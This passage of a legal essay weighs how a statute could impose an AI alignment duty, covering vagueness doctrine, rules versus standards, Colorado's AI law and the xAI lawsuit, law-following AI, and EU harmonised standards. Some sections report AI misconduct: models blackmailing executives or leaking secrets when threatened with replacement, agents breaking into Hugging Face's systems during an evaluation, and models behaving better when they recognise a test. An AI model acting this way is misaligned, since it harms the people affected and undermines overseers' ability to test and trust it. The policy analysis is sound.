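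Clause B is closer to the "serious negligence" that the Court of Justice upheld. "State of the art" is also a familiar measure in EU law, including data protection law, although "reasonably practicable" is less familiar outside Britain and Ireland. The French law shows that these similarities might not be enough, since it too imposed a duty of effort and required only reasonable measures. But French companies had to consider the rights of everyone their suppliers might harm, while a provider under Clause B has to control its own model. The provider's task is clearer still if the law uses the provider's own written intentions as the measure. A cautious legislature could also follow *Intertanko* and allow fines only for patent breaches, with a regulator ordering improvements for lesser ones.

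Clause C refers to an Annex, a technique the Strasbourg court accepts. Read together, the clause and the Annex must let a company foresee what would make it liable, and the Annex may not widen the offence. The main difficulty would be secret tests, which examiners have good reason to use because developers could train a model to pass questions they had already seen. Secret questions are probably acceptable if the Annex states what the tests cover and what score a model needs, much as learner drivers know what an examiner will assess without knowing the route.

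### Guidance, precedents and the first fine

An open term can become clearer after a law is passed. For the purposes of Article 7, "law" includes the rulings of courts, which is why the French decisions since 1957 counted so heavily against Cantoni. Guidance from a regulator doesn't usually have that status, but it still helps a company foresee how the regulator will act. A company whose model did something that the guidance listed as misaligned could hardly claim surprise. The regulator could not, however, use guidance to punish behaviour that the clause itself does not cover, and the guidance would not help it to show that an earlier release was foreseeably illegal. (Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write to support EU laws, have a stronger legal effect than ordinary guidance.)

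A lack of guidance and precedent would be a weaker objection to the first fine than it sounds. In *Soros v. France* (2011), the investor George Soros challenged his conviction for insider trading in shares of the bank Société Générale. Earlier French convictions had involved people with a professional connection to the company whose shares they traded, and he had none. The European Court of Human Rights rejected his complaint by four votes to three. It held that, as an experienced institutional investor, he should have been especially cautious, even though France had never prosecuted anyone in his position. Tamietti, in *Le Principe de Légalité aux Termes de l’Article 7 de la Convention*, suggests that the decision could significantly influence how lawyers interpret the principle of legality across European criminal law.

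A regulator would cite *Soros* and *Cantoni* to argue that AI developers, as specialists, can be expected to know what alignment means. The argument has some force, because large developers employ alignment researchers, publish their work, and know far more about their models than a supermarket manager knows about pharmacology. It would also be odd for a company to advertise its model as aligned and then tell a court that the word has no meaning.

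But Jha and colleagues found that specialists disagree about what the word means. Cantoni could have got a fairly definite answer from a lawyer, whereas a developer that asked three alignment researchers whether its model complied with Clause A might get three different answers, each based on a respectable body of research. Special care helps a company find out what the law requires only if the requirement has a settled meaning.

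The disagreement matters less when the conduct is flagrant. A court could reasonably hold that a developer should have foreseen liability for a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, but a first fine over how a chatbot discusses abortion would be much harder to defend. Under Clause B, the specialists would only have to agree that a competent developer would have taken a particular precaution, which they can do without sharing a definition of alignment.

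### Disputes about individual fines

In the United States, a provider could ask a court to declare an alignment duty void before anyone had enforced it. European courts can also invalidate laws, as the French decision shows, but they more often interpret an open-ended term and then consider whether a particular company could have foreseen its liability. The main dispute in Europe would therefore come later and be narrower than in the United States.

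Regulators sometimes consider legal uncertainty when they set penalties. In 2014 the European Commission found that Motorola had abused its market position by enforcing a court order against Apple over a phone patent. It imposed no fine, partly because the EU courts had not yet ruled on such conduct and national courts had disagreed about it. The first decision under an alignment duty could likewise find a breach without imposing a penalty, which would give other developers a precedent that the first developer lacked.

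If the regulator imposed a fine, the company would be entitled to a thorough review in court. Menarini had complained that Italian law left the competition authority to decide the content of the offence case by case, which is roughly what a regulator would do under Clause A. The European Court of Human Rights found no violation of the right to a fair trial, because Italian judges had examined the evidence and the authority's technical assessments, and could have replaced the fine. Judge András Sajó joined the majority only because the Italian judges had in practice examined the substance of the case, although Italian law had not encouraged them to. Judges reviewing an alignment fine would have to examine the technical evidence about the model rather than simply accept the regulator's opinion that it was misaligned.

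## Should the duty be written as a rule or as a standard?

Clauses B and C would probably both survive a challenge in American and European courts, so a legislature would still have to choose between them. Clause B is a standard, which leaves courts and regulators to work out the details later, and Clause C is a rule, which settles them in advance. The choice affects how much the duty costs, how well companies follow it and how soon it goes out of date. For alignment, the best choice for now is probably a standard for the central duty, with rules for the few matters that are already well understood.

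### What each form costs

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the two forms by their costs. A rule usually costs more to create, because lawmakers have to study the problem and decide what the law should require before anyone acts. A standard usually costs more to use, because each company has to predict what a court would decide, and the court then has to decide it. A rule therefore costs less overall when the same situation recurs often, because lawmakers do the work once and everyone else can look up the answer.

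As an invented example, suppose that a rule on releasing and using AI models costs $10 million to research and write, while a standard costs $1 million. Each time a company decides whether it may release or use a model, finding out what the law requires costs $5,000 under the rule and $100,000 under the standard. Both figures include an average share of the cost of later disputes. Five frontier developers together make 20 such decisions a year. Five thousand small deployers, which are businesses that use models others built, each make one a year.

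| | Decisions in a year | Total cost of the standard | Total cost of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five frontier developers | 20 | $3 million | $10.1 million |
| 5,000 small deployers | 5,000 | $501 million | $35 million |

The rule costs $9 million more to write than the standard and saves $95,000 on each decision, so it breaks even after about 95 decisions. If the rule went out of date after six months and the lawmaker had to write a new one, the year's writing costs would be $20 million and the break-even point would rise to 200 decisions.

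The specimen clauses bind only providers, and few companies build frontier models, so a standard is cheaper than a rule. If the legislature extended the duty to deployers, it should probably write their duty as a rule.

These totals leave out the harm that the duty is supposed to prevent. Kaplow also argued that people are more likely to comply with the law if they can find out cheaply what it requires. A developer that misjudges what a standard requires might release a dangerous model, and the damage could exceed every figure in the table. But a badly chosen rule could lead to the same release even if the developer complied with it.

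Kaplow distinguishes when a law gets its content from how detailed it is. Clause C would be a rule whether its Annex contained one test or a thousand.

### Clarity, ease of application and fit

Diver's 1983 article *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* assesses legal norms by three qualities. A norm is transparent if the people it addresses all understand its words in the same way, accessible if they can apply it to a real case without much effort, and congruent if it produces the behaviour the lawmaker wanted.

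His example was a law on when airline pilots must stop flying. A ban on flying after a pilot's sixtieth birthday is clear and easy to apply, but it grounds some safe pilots and lets some dangerous younger ones continue. A ban on any pilot who "poses an unreasonable risk of an accident" seems to fit the purpose, but people will disagree about whom it covers. Tables that combine age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and other measurements might sort pilots accurately but would take a lot of work to use.

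Diver found that repairing one fault in a rule tends to create another. For example, exempting "reasonably healthy" pilots from an age limit of 60 makes the limit vague again. A test of whether they can lift 150 pounds and run five miles in 40 minutes would be clear, but it has little to do with flying.

Clause B resembles the ban on unreasonable risk. Clause C with a short Annex resembles the age limit. A provider can easily tell whether its model has passed, but a pass may be weak evidence that the model is safe. A longer Annex might fit the purpose better but, like the tables, would be harder to apply.

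The clarity of a norm also depends on its readers. Diver pointed out that "unreasonable risk" would be as clear as an age limit if everyone in aviation took it to mean "older than 60". He suggested testing a norm by asking people to apply it to invented cases. Their agreement with one another would indicate how clear the norm is, their agreement with the lawmaker would indicate its fit, and the time they took would indicate how easy it is to apply. He thought such tests were expensive and imperfect, but a legislature could try a small one with Clause B. It could give safety engineers from several companies descriptions of twenty model releases and ask which providers had taken all reasonably practicable steps. If the engineers mostly disagreed, the clause would need more detail.

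The most important quality varies with the subject. Diver expected lawmakers to value clarity especially for offences that are easy to conceal, such as transporting hazardous chemicals unsafely, and fit especially where mistakes have serious consequences. An alignment duty has both features, because a developer can skip a test without outsiders noticing, and a norm that lets a dangerous model through could be disastrous. This is a reason to split the duty into clear rules for keeping records and reporting incidents, and a more flexible standard for the precautions themselves.

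Diver also noticed that lawmakers usually write the criteria for licences more loosely than prohibitions, because a licensing decision depends on a prediction about future conduct. Clause C is similar to a licence because examiners have to use its tests to predict how a model will behave after release, in situations they have not seen. A few fixed pass marks may be a poor guide to that behaviour.

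### Why alignment strains both forms

Suppose the Annex requires a model to refuse at least 990 of 1,000 requests to deceive a customer. A developer can train the model on similar requests until it passes, and the model may still deceive customers in situations the test does not cover. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) cites the Volkswagen emissions scandal as an example of a company gaming a rule. Keeping the test requests secret makes gaming harder, but a developer can still train for the type of request it expects.

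Tests also go out of date quickly. Schuett and colleagues describe the evaluation of frontier models as more art than science. Results depend heavily on elicitation, which means drawing out what a model can do, for instance with better prompts or tools. An Annex that required this year's elicitation methods could miss behaviour that next year's methods would reveal. A rule about training would have a similar problem. If the law required developers to train their models on people's ratings, they would have to keep doing so after somebody invented a better method, and would have less reason to look for one.

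Standards have a different weakness, because they work best where people already share a practice. A judge deciding whether a driver took reasonable care can draw on common experience of driving and on many earlier cases. For alignment, a judge would have little of either to draw on. Jha and colleagues found that researchers disagree about what "alignment" means, and Schuett and colleagues wrote in 2024 that best practices for testing models for dangerous capabilities did not yet exist.

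The small number of frontier developers makes a standard cheap in the example above, but it also makes this problem worse, because few disputes will reach a court. Five companies might produce one judgment every few years, and by then engineers might have abandoned the methods it discussed. A regulator would probably have to issue guidance to supply most of the detail that judges supply for drivers.

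### Principles first, rules later

Schuett and colleagues recommend that lawmakers begin with high-level principles and add rules as knowledge improves. Under principles-based regulation, the law states a broad goal and companies decide how to meet it. British financial firms, for example, must show that treating customers fairly is central to their business. In Kaplow's terms, such a principle is a very open standard.

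Schuett and colleagues argue that lawmakers should prescribe specific behaviour only if they understand the risk and know that the behaviour would reduce it. They think neither is true of most risks from frontier AI. Developers know more, because they employ many of the leading safety researchers and have full access to their own models. But competition pushes developers to spend too little on safety, so lawmakers cannot simply trust them.

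Schuett and colleagues therefore propose combining loose wording with close supervision. The law might require developers to reduce risks "to an acceptable level". Before deploying a new model, a developer might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its system is safe enough. Independent experts would test models and check whether companies had followed their own policies, and some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices. As good practices emerged, the regulator would turn them into rules.

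Schuett and colleagues consider each requirement separately and think lawmakers can already specify some of them, such as the categories of information that developers must report about their models. California's 2025 law on frontier models, SB 53, contains duties of this kind.

The proposal rests on seven stated assumptions, and Schuett and colleagues accept that relying more on rules might be better if some of them are wrong. For alignment, the most doubtful assumption is that regulators who know too little to write detailed rules can still judge whether a company's practices are adequate, because judging is much easier than specifying. This is often true, as when an inspector recognises a weak lock without being able to design a strong one. But nobody can yet inspect a model and verify that it is aligned, so a regulator might be unable to tell a sound safety case from a persuasive but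 mistaken one.

Developers' incentives could also undermine either form. A company that wants to save money can interpret a principle in its own favour, or comply with the letter of a rule and ignore its purpose. Schuett and colleagues admit that it is unclear whether this favours rules or principles, but it does make supervision essential to their plan. If a legislature passed the principles without funding a capable regulator, the law would be uncertain and would not make AI safer.

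American nuclear regulation is a precedent for moving in the opposite direction. It began with detailed rules and moved towards principles from the 1990s, after the rules had failed to prevent the Three Mile Island accident and had come to seem too burdensome. But the first nuclear regulators knew more about the technology than industry did, because the American military had developed it, whereas AI regulators start with less knowledge than the companies they supervise.

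Schuett and colleagues assume that frontier developers can handle legal uncertainty because they are large and rich. That may be true commercially, but a court will not uphold a penalty under an unclear law just because the defendant could afford good lawyers. One of their sample principles, that frontier AI systems "should be safe and secure", is an outcome duty and has some of the same problems as Clause A. Fines would be most open to challenge in the early years, before any rules had clarified the principle, so Clause B would be a safer starting point.

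### Colorado's duty of reasonable care

Colorado passed an open standard for AI in 2024 and replaced it two years later, before it had taken effect. The original law, SB 24-205, required developers and deployers of "high-risk" AI systems to use reasonable care to protect consumers from "algorithmic discrimination", which is roughly unfair treatment by an automated system because of characteristics such as race or sex. The law covered systems used in important decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. According to *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (Cahill, 2026), only the state's attorney general could enforce it, with civil penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

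The reasonable-care duty was a duty of effort, like Clause B, though it concerned discrimination rather than unintended behaviour in general. The law also imposed more specific duties, such as assessing a system's impact and making disclosures to the attorney general.

Technology companies, business groups and some consumer advocates criticised Colorado's law from the start. In August 2025 legislators could not agree on how to amend it, so they postponed its effective date from 1 February to 30 June 2026. Diver's analysis helps to explain the delay. He expected legislatures to favour open wording because members who disagree about details can still vote for it, and in Colorado the disagreement returned as soon as companies had to prepare for the law.

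On 9 April 2026 xAI sued the attorney general, Philip Weiser, in federal court (*X.AI v. Weiser*). xAI claimed that the law was unconstitutionally vague because it left key terms undefined and relied on the attorney general to explain them in later rules. According to Cahill, these terms included "high-risk artificial intelligence system", "algorithmic discrimination" and "historical discrimination".

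The claim is a direct objection to starting with a principle and adding rules later, because companies may have to obey the principle before the rules exist. But xAI weakened its argument that the term had no definition by also arguing that the definition was unlawful. It claimed that the law's definition of algorithmic discrimination violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by exempting efforts to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

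The terms Cahill lists concern which systems the law covered and what harm companies had to prevent, and "reasonable care" is not among them. The weak words in Clause B are also "those responsible for it", not "reasonably practicable".

xAI made two further claims. It argued that the law violated free speech by forcing it to change its chatbot's training and answers and to publish statements about bias, and that Colorado was regulating activity outside its borders. The U.S. Department of Justice joined the case on xAI's side and filed its own complaint on 24 April. Mondaq (2026) describes that complaint as objecting to compelled speech, to duties that required companies to take account of race and sex, and to the burden of compliance. Vagueness is not among the objections it lists.

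Three days later a magistrate judge, Cyrus Chung, approved an agreement between xAI and the attorney general. xAI would not ask for a preliminary injunction until the attorney general had adopted final rules under the 2024 law or any replacement. It would then have 28 days to ask for one. The attorney general would not enforce the 2024 law, or investigate violations of it, until 14 days after the court had ruled on that request. The judge approved terms that both sides had accepted and did not decide whether any part of the law was unconstitutional, although Mondaq describes the order as "blocking" enforcement.

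Legislators introduced a replacement, SB 26-189, on 1 May, and it became law on 14 May. It removes the duties to prevent algorithmic discrimination and to carry out impact assessments. From 1 January 2027 businesses must instead tell people when they use automated technology in an important decision about them. If the decision goes against someone, the business must explain the technology's role in plain language within 30 days. That person can also have inaccurate data corrected and ask for a human review. Developers must give deployers technical documentation about the system's intended uses and limitations.

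A regulator can easily check most of these duties, such as whether a business sent the explanation within 30 days. But a business could send every notice on time and still use a system that discriminates, without breaching this law. Clause C has the same defect.

The new law still contains some open wording. For instance, it applies to technology that "materially influences" a decision, and the attorney general has to adopt rules to implement it. During the law's first three years, the attorney general must also give companies 60 days to correct an alleged violation before taking action. An alignment duty could include a similar correction period, which would make a first penalty fairer while the duty's meaning was still unsettled, but would be little use against a model that had already caused a disaster.

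The lawsuit may have hurried the legislature, but it was not the only cause. A working group set up by the governor had published proposed amendments on 17 March, more than three weeks before xAI sued. No court ruled on vagueness before the legislature replaced the law, so the case is not a precedent against duties of reasonable care. But it does show that legislators can abandon such a duty before anyone enforces it, especially if its details are still unsettled when companies have to comply.

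Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that the attorney general published proposed rules for the new law on 11 August 2026 and scheduled a hearing for 26 October. He has until 1 January 2027 to finish the rules, and xAI can then ask for its injunction. If xAI still argues that the law is vague, the court will consider a law that no longer contains the duty of reasonable care.

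## Could the duty refer to existing law instead of human values?

A legislature that cannot agree on what "human values" means could refer to norms that it already has. The duty would then require an AI system to obey the law that would bind a human in its place. Clause A might become: "A provider shall ensure that its model does nothing that would be a crime or a tort if a human did it." (A tort is a civil wrong, such as negligence, for which the victim can sue.)

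Legislators have already proposed similar wording in a 2025 Rhode Island bill, which *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) cites. The bill would make developers liable for harm that certain AI models cause to third parties, even if the developers were not at fault. This would apply if the same conduct by "an adult human of sound mind" would be negligence, an intentional tort or a crime.

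The new wording settles the case of the man who wants an AI assistant to pose as a bank and take his neighbour's savings. The assistant must refuse because this is fraud, regardless of whose intentions count. The wording also closes the gap in Clause B for providers that intend their models to deceive.

### Why law might be a better target than values

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that law is a more legitimate target than values. A developer that aligns a model with values has to choose those values, and nobody elected the developer. In early 2024, Google's Gemini, which had been adjusted to produce more diverse pictures, drew racially diverse German soldiers from 1943. It also refused to draw a white couple, although it drew couples of other races. Many people concluded that such products reflected the politics of the companies' staff. In a democracy, by contrast, the public can influence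 how laws are made and can change them later.

Kolt and colleagues add that courts usually have to give reasons for their decisions, whereas outsiders often cannot see how a developer chose its principles. A duty that refers to existing law would also change whenever that law changed, unlike Clause C's Annex. If a legislature banned a new kind of fraud, models would have to avoid it without anyone amending the alignment duty.

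The argument is weaker where the law is bad. Hernandez Delgado (2025) points out in *The Law-Following AI Framework* that laws can lag behind social change or reflect the biases of dominant groups. Kolt and colleagues say a well-aligned system clearly should not comply with laws that support genocide or slavery, but warn that letting systems choose which laws to follow could erode the rule of law. Somebody would therefore still have to make some moral choices, though far fewer than a full account of human values would require.

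### What law-following AI would require

O'Keefe and colleagues apply their proposal to AI agents, which they define as systems that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer. No such system existed when they wrote, and they think a statute should probably use a less demanding definition.

The paper contrasts law-following agents with "AI henchmen", which serve their principal (the person they work for) loyally and break the law whenever it benefits that person. A henchman can still appear law-abiding, just as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit because a police search would be worse for him than arriving late. An agent perfectly aligned with a criminal's intentions would be a henchman.

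O'Keefe and colleagues give priority to central parts of criminal and constitutional law and to basic tort law. They leave open what else to include, and they don't demand perfect obedience to every law. They think the case is strongest for agents that do government work. Human officials sometimes refuse illegal orders, and a government staffed by AI agents that obey such orders would lose that protection. Suing afterwards often helps little, because legal immunities protect many officials and the state itself.

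The duty would apply to the agent as a "legal actor", an entity that has legal duties but need not have rights. Companies are legal persons and have both, but young children have rights and few duties, which shows that the law can separate the two. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that if something can understand a legal duty and adjust its behaviour, the law can reasonably impose that duty on it. They write that if a knife could perceive that someone was about to commit murder with it and could retract its blade, we could reasonably require it to do so.

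Hernandez Delgado finds precedents in Europe. Spanish investment funds and British authorised unit trusts (also investment funds) are not legal persons, but they hold separate assets and regulators can sanction them. An AI agent could likewise have a pool of money for paying fines and need a regulator's authorisation before starting work.

These precedents show that personhood is unnecessary, but people make the decisions for investment funds. A fine on an agent's pool of money would change the agent's behaviour only if its developer cared about the loss. If the arrangement also protected the developer's other assets, it would weaken the developer's incentive to build a law-abiding agent. O'Keefe and colleagues want to avoid weakening that incentive, and would also require developers and users to ensure that their agents follow the law.

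If the duty binds only providers, as in the specimen clauses, the legislature may not need the new status. The words "if a human did it" let a court assess a model's conduct without deciding whether the model has duties of its own. California's law on frontier models already describes some risks this way.

O'Keefe and colleagues propose enforcing the duty through both penalties and permits. People who developed, possessed, deployed or used henchmen could face fines and damages claims. In high-stakes settings, especially government, anyone who wanted to deploy an agent would first have to show that it follows the law. Other measures could void contracts or official acts that agents had brought about, or deny henchmen access to large computing facilities.

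### Two wider programmes

Kolt and colleagues use "legal alignment" for a broader research programme. Besides training AI systems to comply with the law, they want to use judges' methods of interpretation to help systems apply unclear instructions, and to borrow legal structures such as a trustee's duty of loyalty. Most of this needs no new legislation, because a developer can train a model to act as if human law applied to it. However, they suggest that regulators could require testing, certification or safety cases for legal alignment.

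Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, complains that earlier writers treated law as an umpire that penalises badly aligned systems. He wants law to be a coach, with systems learning from statutes and cases how to behave well. Suppose a user asks ChatGPT to book the best hotel in Speedway, Indiana, on the day of the Indianapolis 500 motor race, when a room costs $1,000. ChatGPT would learn from the law of agency, which governs people who act for others, to serve the user and not choose a hotel that pays OpenAI more commission. Contract law's methods of interpretation would help it work out whether the user would accept a cheaper room in neighbouring Indianapolis. Criminal law would stop it from blackmailing the hotelier for a discount.

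Only O'Keefe and colleagues centre their proposal on a new legal duty. Boeglin mainly describes how to design a helpful system, and a regulator could hardly fine a company for a failure of helpfulness, such as a chatbot booking the wrong hotel. The agreement among the three works is also weaker evidence than it seems, because O'Keefe and Boeglin were both core contributors to the paper by Kolt and colleagues.

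### A competitor's confidential file

Suppose a sales manager gives her company's AI agent a folder and tells it to "handle this before Friday's bid". The folder contains a rival's price list, marked "confidential" on every page, and an email showing that one of the rival's engineers secretly copied the list on his last day at work.

If the prices are a trade secret, American law settles the main question. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 prohibits anyone from using a trade secret without consent if they know, or have reason to know, that it came from someone who obtained it by improper means such as theft. A human analyst who had read the email could not legally use the prices in the bid, so neither could the agent. The manager's instruction would not change this, because agents have no duty to obey unlawful orders. A system aligned only with the manager's intentions would use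 the file, while one aligned with "human values" would have to weigh loyalty to the manager's company against fairness to its rival.

Without the email, the case is much less clear. The word "confidential" does not prove that the list is a trade secret or that anyone stole it. The rival might have sent it to a customer who was free to pass it on. Legislators also wrote "reason to know" with people in mind. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a court could treat an AI system as knowing any information someone gives it while it is working. This would cover the email if the manager had pasted it into her request, but perhaps not if the agent could have opened it but didn't.

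Suppose the agent estimates a 20% chance that using the list is illegal. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open how much legal risk an agent may take. An agent allowed to take none would have to refuse a lot of ordinary business. It may also be unclear which law applies if the manager is in Munich, the servers are in Ireland and the rival is in Texas.

The prohibition doesn't cover what the agent should do after it refuses, but Boeglin's approach helps with this. Under agency law, the agent would owe loyalty to the company, so it would probably raise the problem with the manager or the company's lawyers before contacting the rival. It might also ask what the manager meant by "handle", since she may have wanted it to lock the file away.

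### Objections

The example depends on "reason to know", and much of the law, including negligence, consists of similar open standards. Kolt and colleagues reply that any rule in ordinary language is ambiguous, including the principles developers now write for their models, and that law at least has precedents and methods for resolving disputes. This reply is good for fraud or computer hacking but weaker for negligence, because a phrase that is clear in one setting can be too vague in another, as "best interests of children" was in *NetChoice*. A legislature would reduce that risk by listing particular offences instead of referring to the whole law.

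Many offences also require a mental state, such as intent or knowledge, and people disagree about whether AI systems have mental states. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that courts already infer people's intentions from outward evidence. For an AI agent, that evidence could include its instructions, training and written reasoning, although they accept that the reasoning may not show how the agent reached its decision.

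Alternatively, they suggest leaving out the mental element. An agent would then commit a version of deceptive business practice if it made a false statement to obtain property when a reasonable person with the same information and abilities would have expected harm. This offence would be easier to prove, but it would be new. A legislature that rewrote many offences this way would lose much of the advantage of relying on existing law.

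Another objection is that the law permits much harm. If the rival had published its prices by mistake, the agent might lawfully use them to undercut every bid until the rival closed. Conduct that is harmless when one person does it may also be dangerous when millions of agents do it at once. Kolt and colleagues accept this and call legal alignment a "lower bound", which other kinds of alignment have to supplement. They also note that an AI system can obey the law too strictly, as when a self-driving car refuses to break the speed limit in a medical emergency.

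Differences between countries' laws are a smaller problem for a statute than for a developer choosing a target voluntarily, because a legislature can refer to its own law. A provider that sells its model in thirty countries would still have to deal with thirty legal systems, some of which would conflict. Kolt and colleagues suggest starting from the existing rules that courts use to decide which country's law applies.

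Hernandez Delgado raises the deeper problem that a system that follows only the letter of the law will find loopholes. To follow the spirit, it has to work out a law's purpose, which Hernandez Delgado argues is the value alignment problem again. Working out a law's purpose is similar to value alignment, but judges infer purposes from a particular text and earlier decisions, and a higher court can correct them. That leaves less room for disagreement than a reference to human values alone.

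### Is a law-abiding model easier to build?

O'Keefe and colleagues accept that AI agents will not follow the law by default, because nobody can yet reliably make an agent do what its developer intends. Hernandez Delgado argues that they give no technical reason to think that aligning AI with law is easier than aligning it with values.

The main evidence for this criticism comes from experiments that Anthropic researchers published in 2025. They gave 16 models harmless goals in simulated companies, then either threatened to replace the models or made the company's goals conflict with theirs. According to Hernandez Delgado, every major model did something harmful in at least some runs, such as blackmailing an executive or leaking secrets. Explicitly telling the models not to do these things reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it. Blackmail is plainly illegal, so defining the target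 more clearly would not have helped.

In a more encouraging study by the Luxembourg Tech School, researchers gave eight models 322 requests for help violating the laws of war, and most of the models refused more than 90% of the time. But the violations were obvious, and a model that refuses a user's illegal request may still break the law on its own initiative.

The scenarios in Anthropic's experiments were artificial, and developers have since replaced the models tested. But OpenAI's published specification already required its models to comply with applicable laws in February 2025, and its agents still broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cyber evaluation. This is weak evidence about how the agents would treat ordinary customers, but it shows that a written instruction to obey the law does not ensure compliance.

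Referring to existing law therefore makes it easier to specify how a model should act, but not to ensure that it does. The rewritten Clause A would still punish a careful provider for any illegal act by its model. A fairer version would borrow from Clause B and require providers to take all reasonably practicable steps to prevent a model from doing anything that would be a listed crime if a human did it.

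### Proving a breach

A breach is easiest to prove when the duty concerns a particular act. If an AI agent broke into a rival's server, investigators could use much the same evidence as they would against a human hacker, such as access logs and messages. A court would not need a theory of alignment to decide whether the break-in would have been illegal for a human.

It would be much harder to prove that a developer had failed to design an agent to follow the law. Neither a single violation nor a clean record would settle the question, because O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a law-following agent might occasionally break the law, and a henchman also obeys the law when it expects to be caught breaking it. The two would behave differently when they thought nobody was watching, but testing may not reveal this because some models can recognise a test and behave better during it.

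Hernandez Delgado therefore recommends treating permission to deploy an agent as a licence that a regulator keeps under review and can withdraw. The developer would have to retest the agent whenever it gained new tools or more autonomy. This would limit the damage from a mistaken approval, but the regulator would still have to rely on tests when first deciding whether to allow deployment.

A legislature could avoid the question of design by making developers liable only for particular illegal acts, as the Rhode Island bill does. Claimants could then prove their cases with ordinary evidence, but only after an agent had harmed someone. Such a law would also do little about AI agents used by the government, because immunities often block claims. These are the agents for which O'Keefe and colleagues most want proof before deployment.

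## Can technical standards define what aligned means?

A legislature could also leave the definition of "aligned" to engineers. Technical standards already make many vague words in European law precise. For example, EU law requires toys to be safe, and a technical standard specifies how hard an examiner should pull on a teddy bear's eye to see whether it comes off.

Standards bodies could define part of what an alignment duty requires, because they have experience specifying how a company should document, test and monitor a product. They are much less suited to deciding which values a model should follow. The European Commission has not asked them for a standard on alignment, and the standards it did request for the AI Act are years late.

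### The European method

Since 1985, EU product laws have mostly stated "essential requirements" and left the technical details to harmonised standards. A recognised European body writes these standards at the European Commission's request to support a particular law. Regulation 1025/2012 sets out the procedure, which the Commission described in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman.

The Commission sends a request to one or more of the three recognised bodies. A committee of experts then drafts the standard and tries to reach consensus. The Commission checks the finished text against the law and its request. If satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. Member states and the European Parliament can object afterwards, in which case the Commission decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

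Once a standard's reference is published, companies that follow the standard get a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities treat them as complying with the law until somebody shows otherwise. Article 40 of the AI Act gives this effect to standards for general-purpose models and for "high-risk" AI systems. The European Commission's online guide to the law, *AI Act*, lists software that sorts CVs or scores exams among the high-risk systems.

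Suppose a company sells CV-sorting software in the EU. Article 17 of the Act will require it to have a quality management system, a set of procedures for controlling its own work. If the company follows the harmonised standard on quality management, it will be presumed to meet that requirement. It can instead design its own procedures, but then it has to convince the authorities that they are good enough. The presumption extends only to the requirements that a standard covers, as the European Commission noted in its request to the standards bodies. Following the quality management standard would therefore not help the company show that its software is accurate.

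If the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or produce an inadequate standard, Article 41 lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself. These also create a presumption of conformity. A provider that doesn't follow them has to show that its own solution is at least equivalent.

This method would help with the vagueness of Clause A, which requires a model to be aligned with human values. A provider could read the standard before releasing its model, follow it, and be fairly confident of avoiding a fine. But the method depends on somebody writing the standard.

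### One standard by late 2026

In May 2023, the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the European committees for general and for electrotechnical standardisation, for standards on high-risk AI systems. The two bodies, which have a joint committee on AI, missed the first deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one of August 2025, according to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament research service briefing updated in October 2026.

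In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called an exceptional and temporary measure. If a draft received enough support when they sent it to their national members for comment, they would publish it without the usual formal vote and deal with any comments in the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). This saves time, but a standard could take legal effect while experts' objections to it remain unanswered.

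The first standard, EN 18286, concerns quality management. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and it became applicable on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. The law firm Arthur Cox confirms in its *Horizon Scanner* (2026) that the standard gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the standard's subject as governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. Such procedures can make a company record its aims and check its work, but a company with excellent records can still build a system that behaves badly.

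The other standards were still drafts. CEN-CENELEC's national members received *AI Risk Management* (2026) for comment in May 2026. CEN-CENELEC plans to publish *prEN 18282*, on cybersecurity, in January 2027 and *prEN 18229-1*, on keeping logs of what a system does, in May 2027.

The delay has already led the EU to amend the AI Act through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation is dated 8 July 2026 and took effect on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Its recitals, in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026), give the late standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected. The amendment postponed the duties for most high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* reports that duties for high-risk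 systems built into regulated products now start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

None of these standards is about alignment. The Commission's request covers the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as data quality, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Some of these requirements overlap with alignment on the intent reading, because a robust system that people can supervise is more likely to do what they intend. But the requirements were written for uses like exam scoring and recruitment, where the system has a narrow task.

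An alignment duty would mainly concern general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. According to the European Parliament, the Commission had not requested any standards for these models as of October 2026. The Commission instead refers their providers to a voluntary code of practice, which does not create a presumption of conformity. It probably could not immediately adopt common specifications in place of standards, because Article 41 allows them only after it has requested a standard.

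If a legislature passed Clause A and expected standards bodies to explain it, similar delays would leave it with two options. It could postpone the duty, as the EU did with its duties for high-risk systems, or let companies face fines under a duty that was still undefined.

The Commission has since proposed reforms that would cut the average time to develop a European standard from six years to four and clarify when the Commission can use common specifications, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*. Four years is still about as long as ChatGPT has existed, so a standard that fixed particular tests for alignment would probably be out of date before it was published. A standard on record-keeping might last much longer.

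### Are harmonised standards law?

Private organisations write harmonised standards and companies don't have to follow them, yet the standards affect whether a company has complied with the law. The European Court of Justice has addressed this odd legal status in two important cases.

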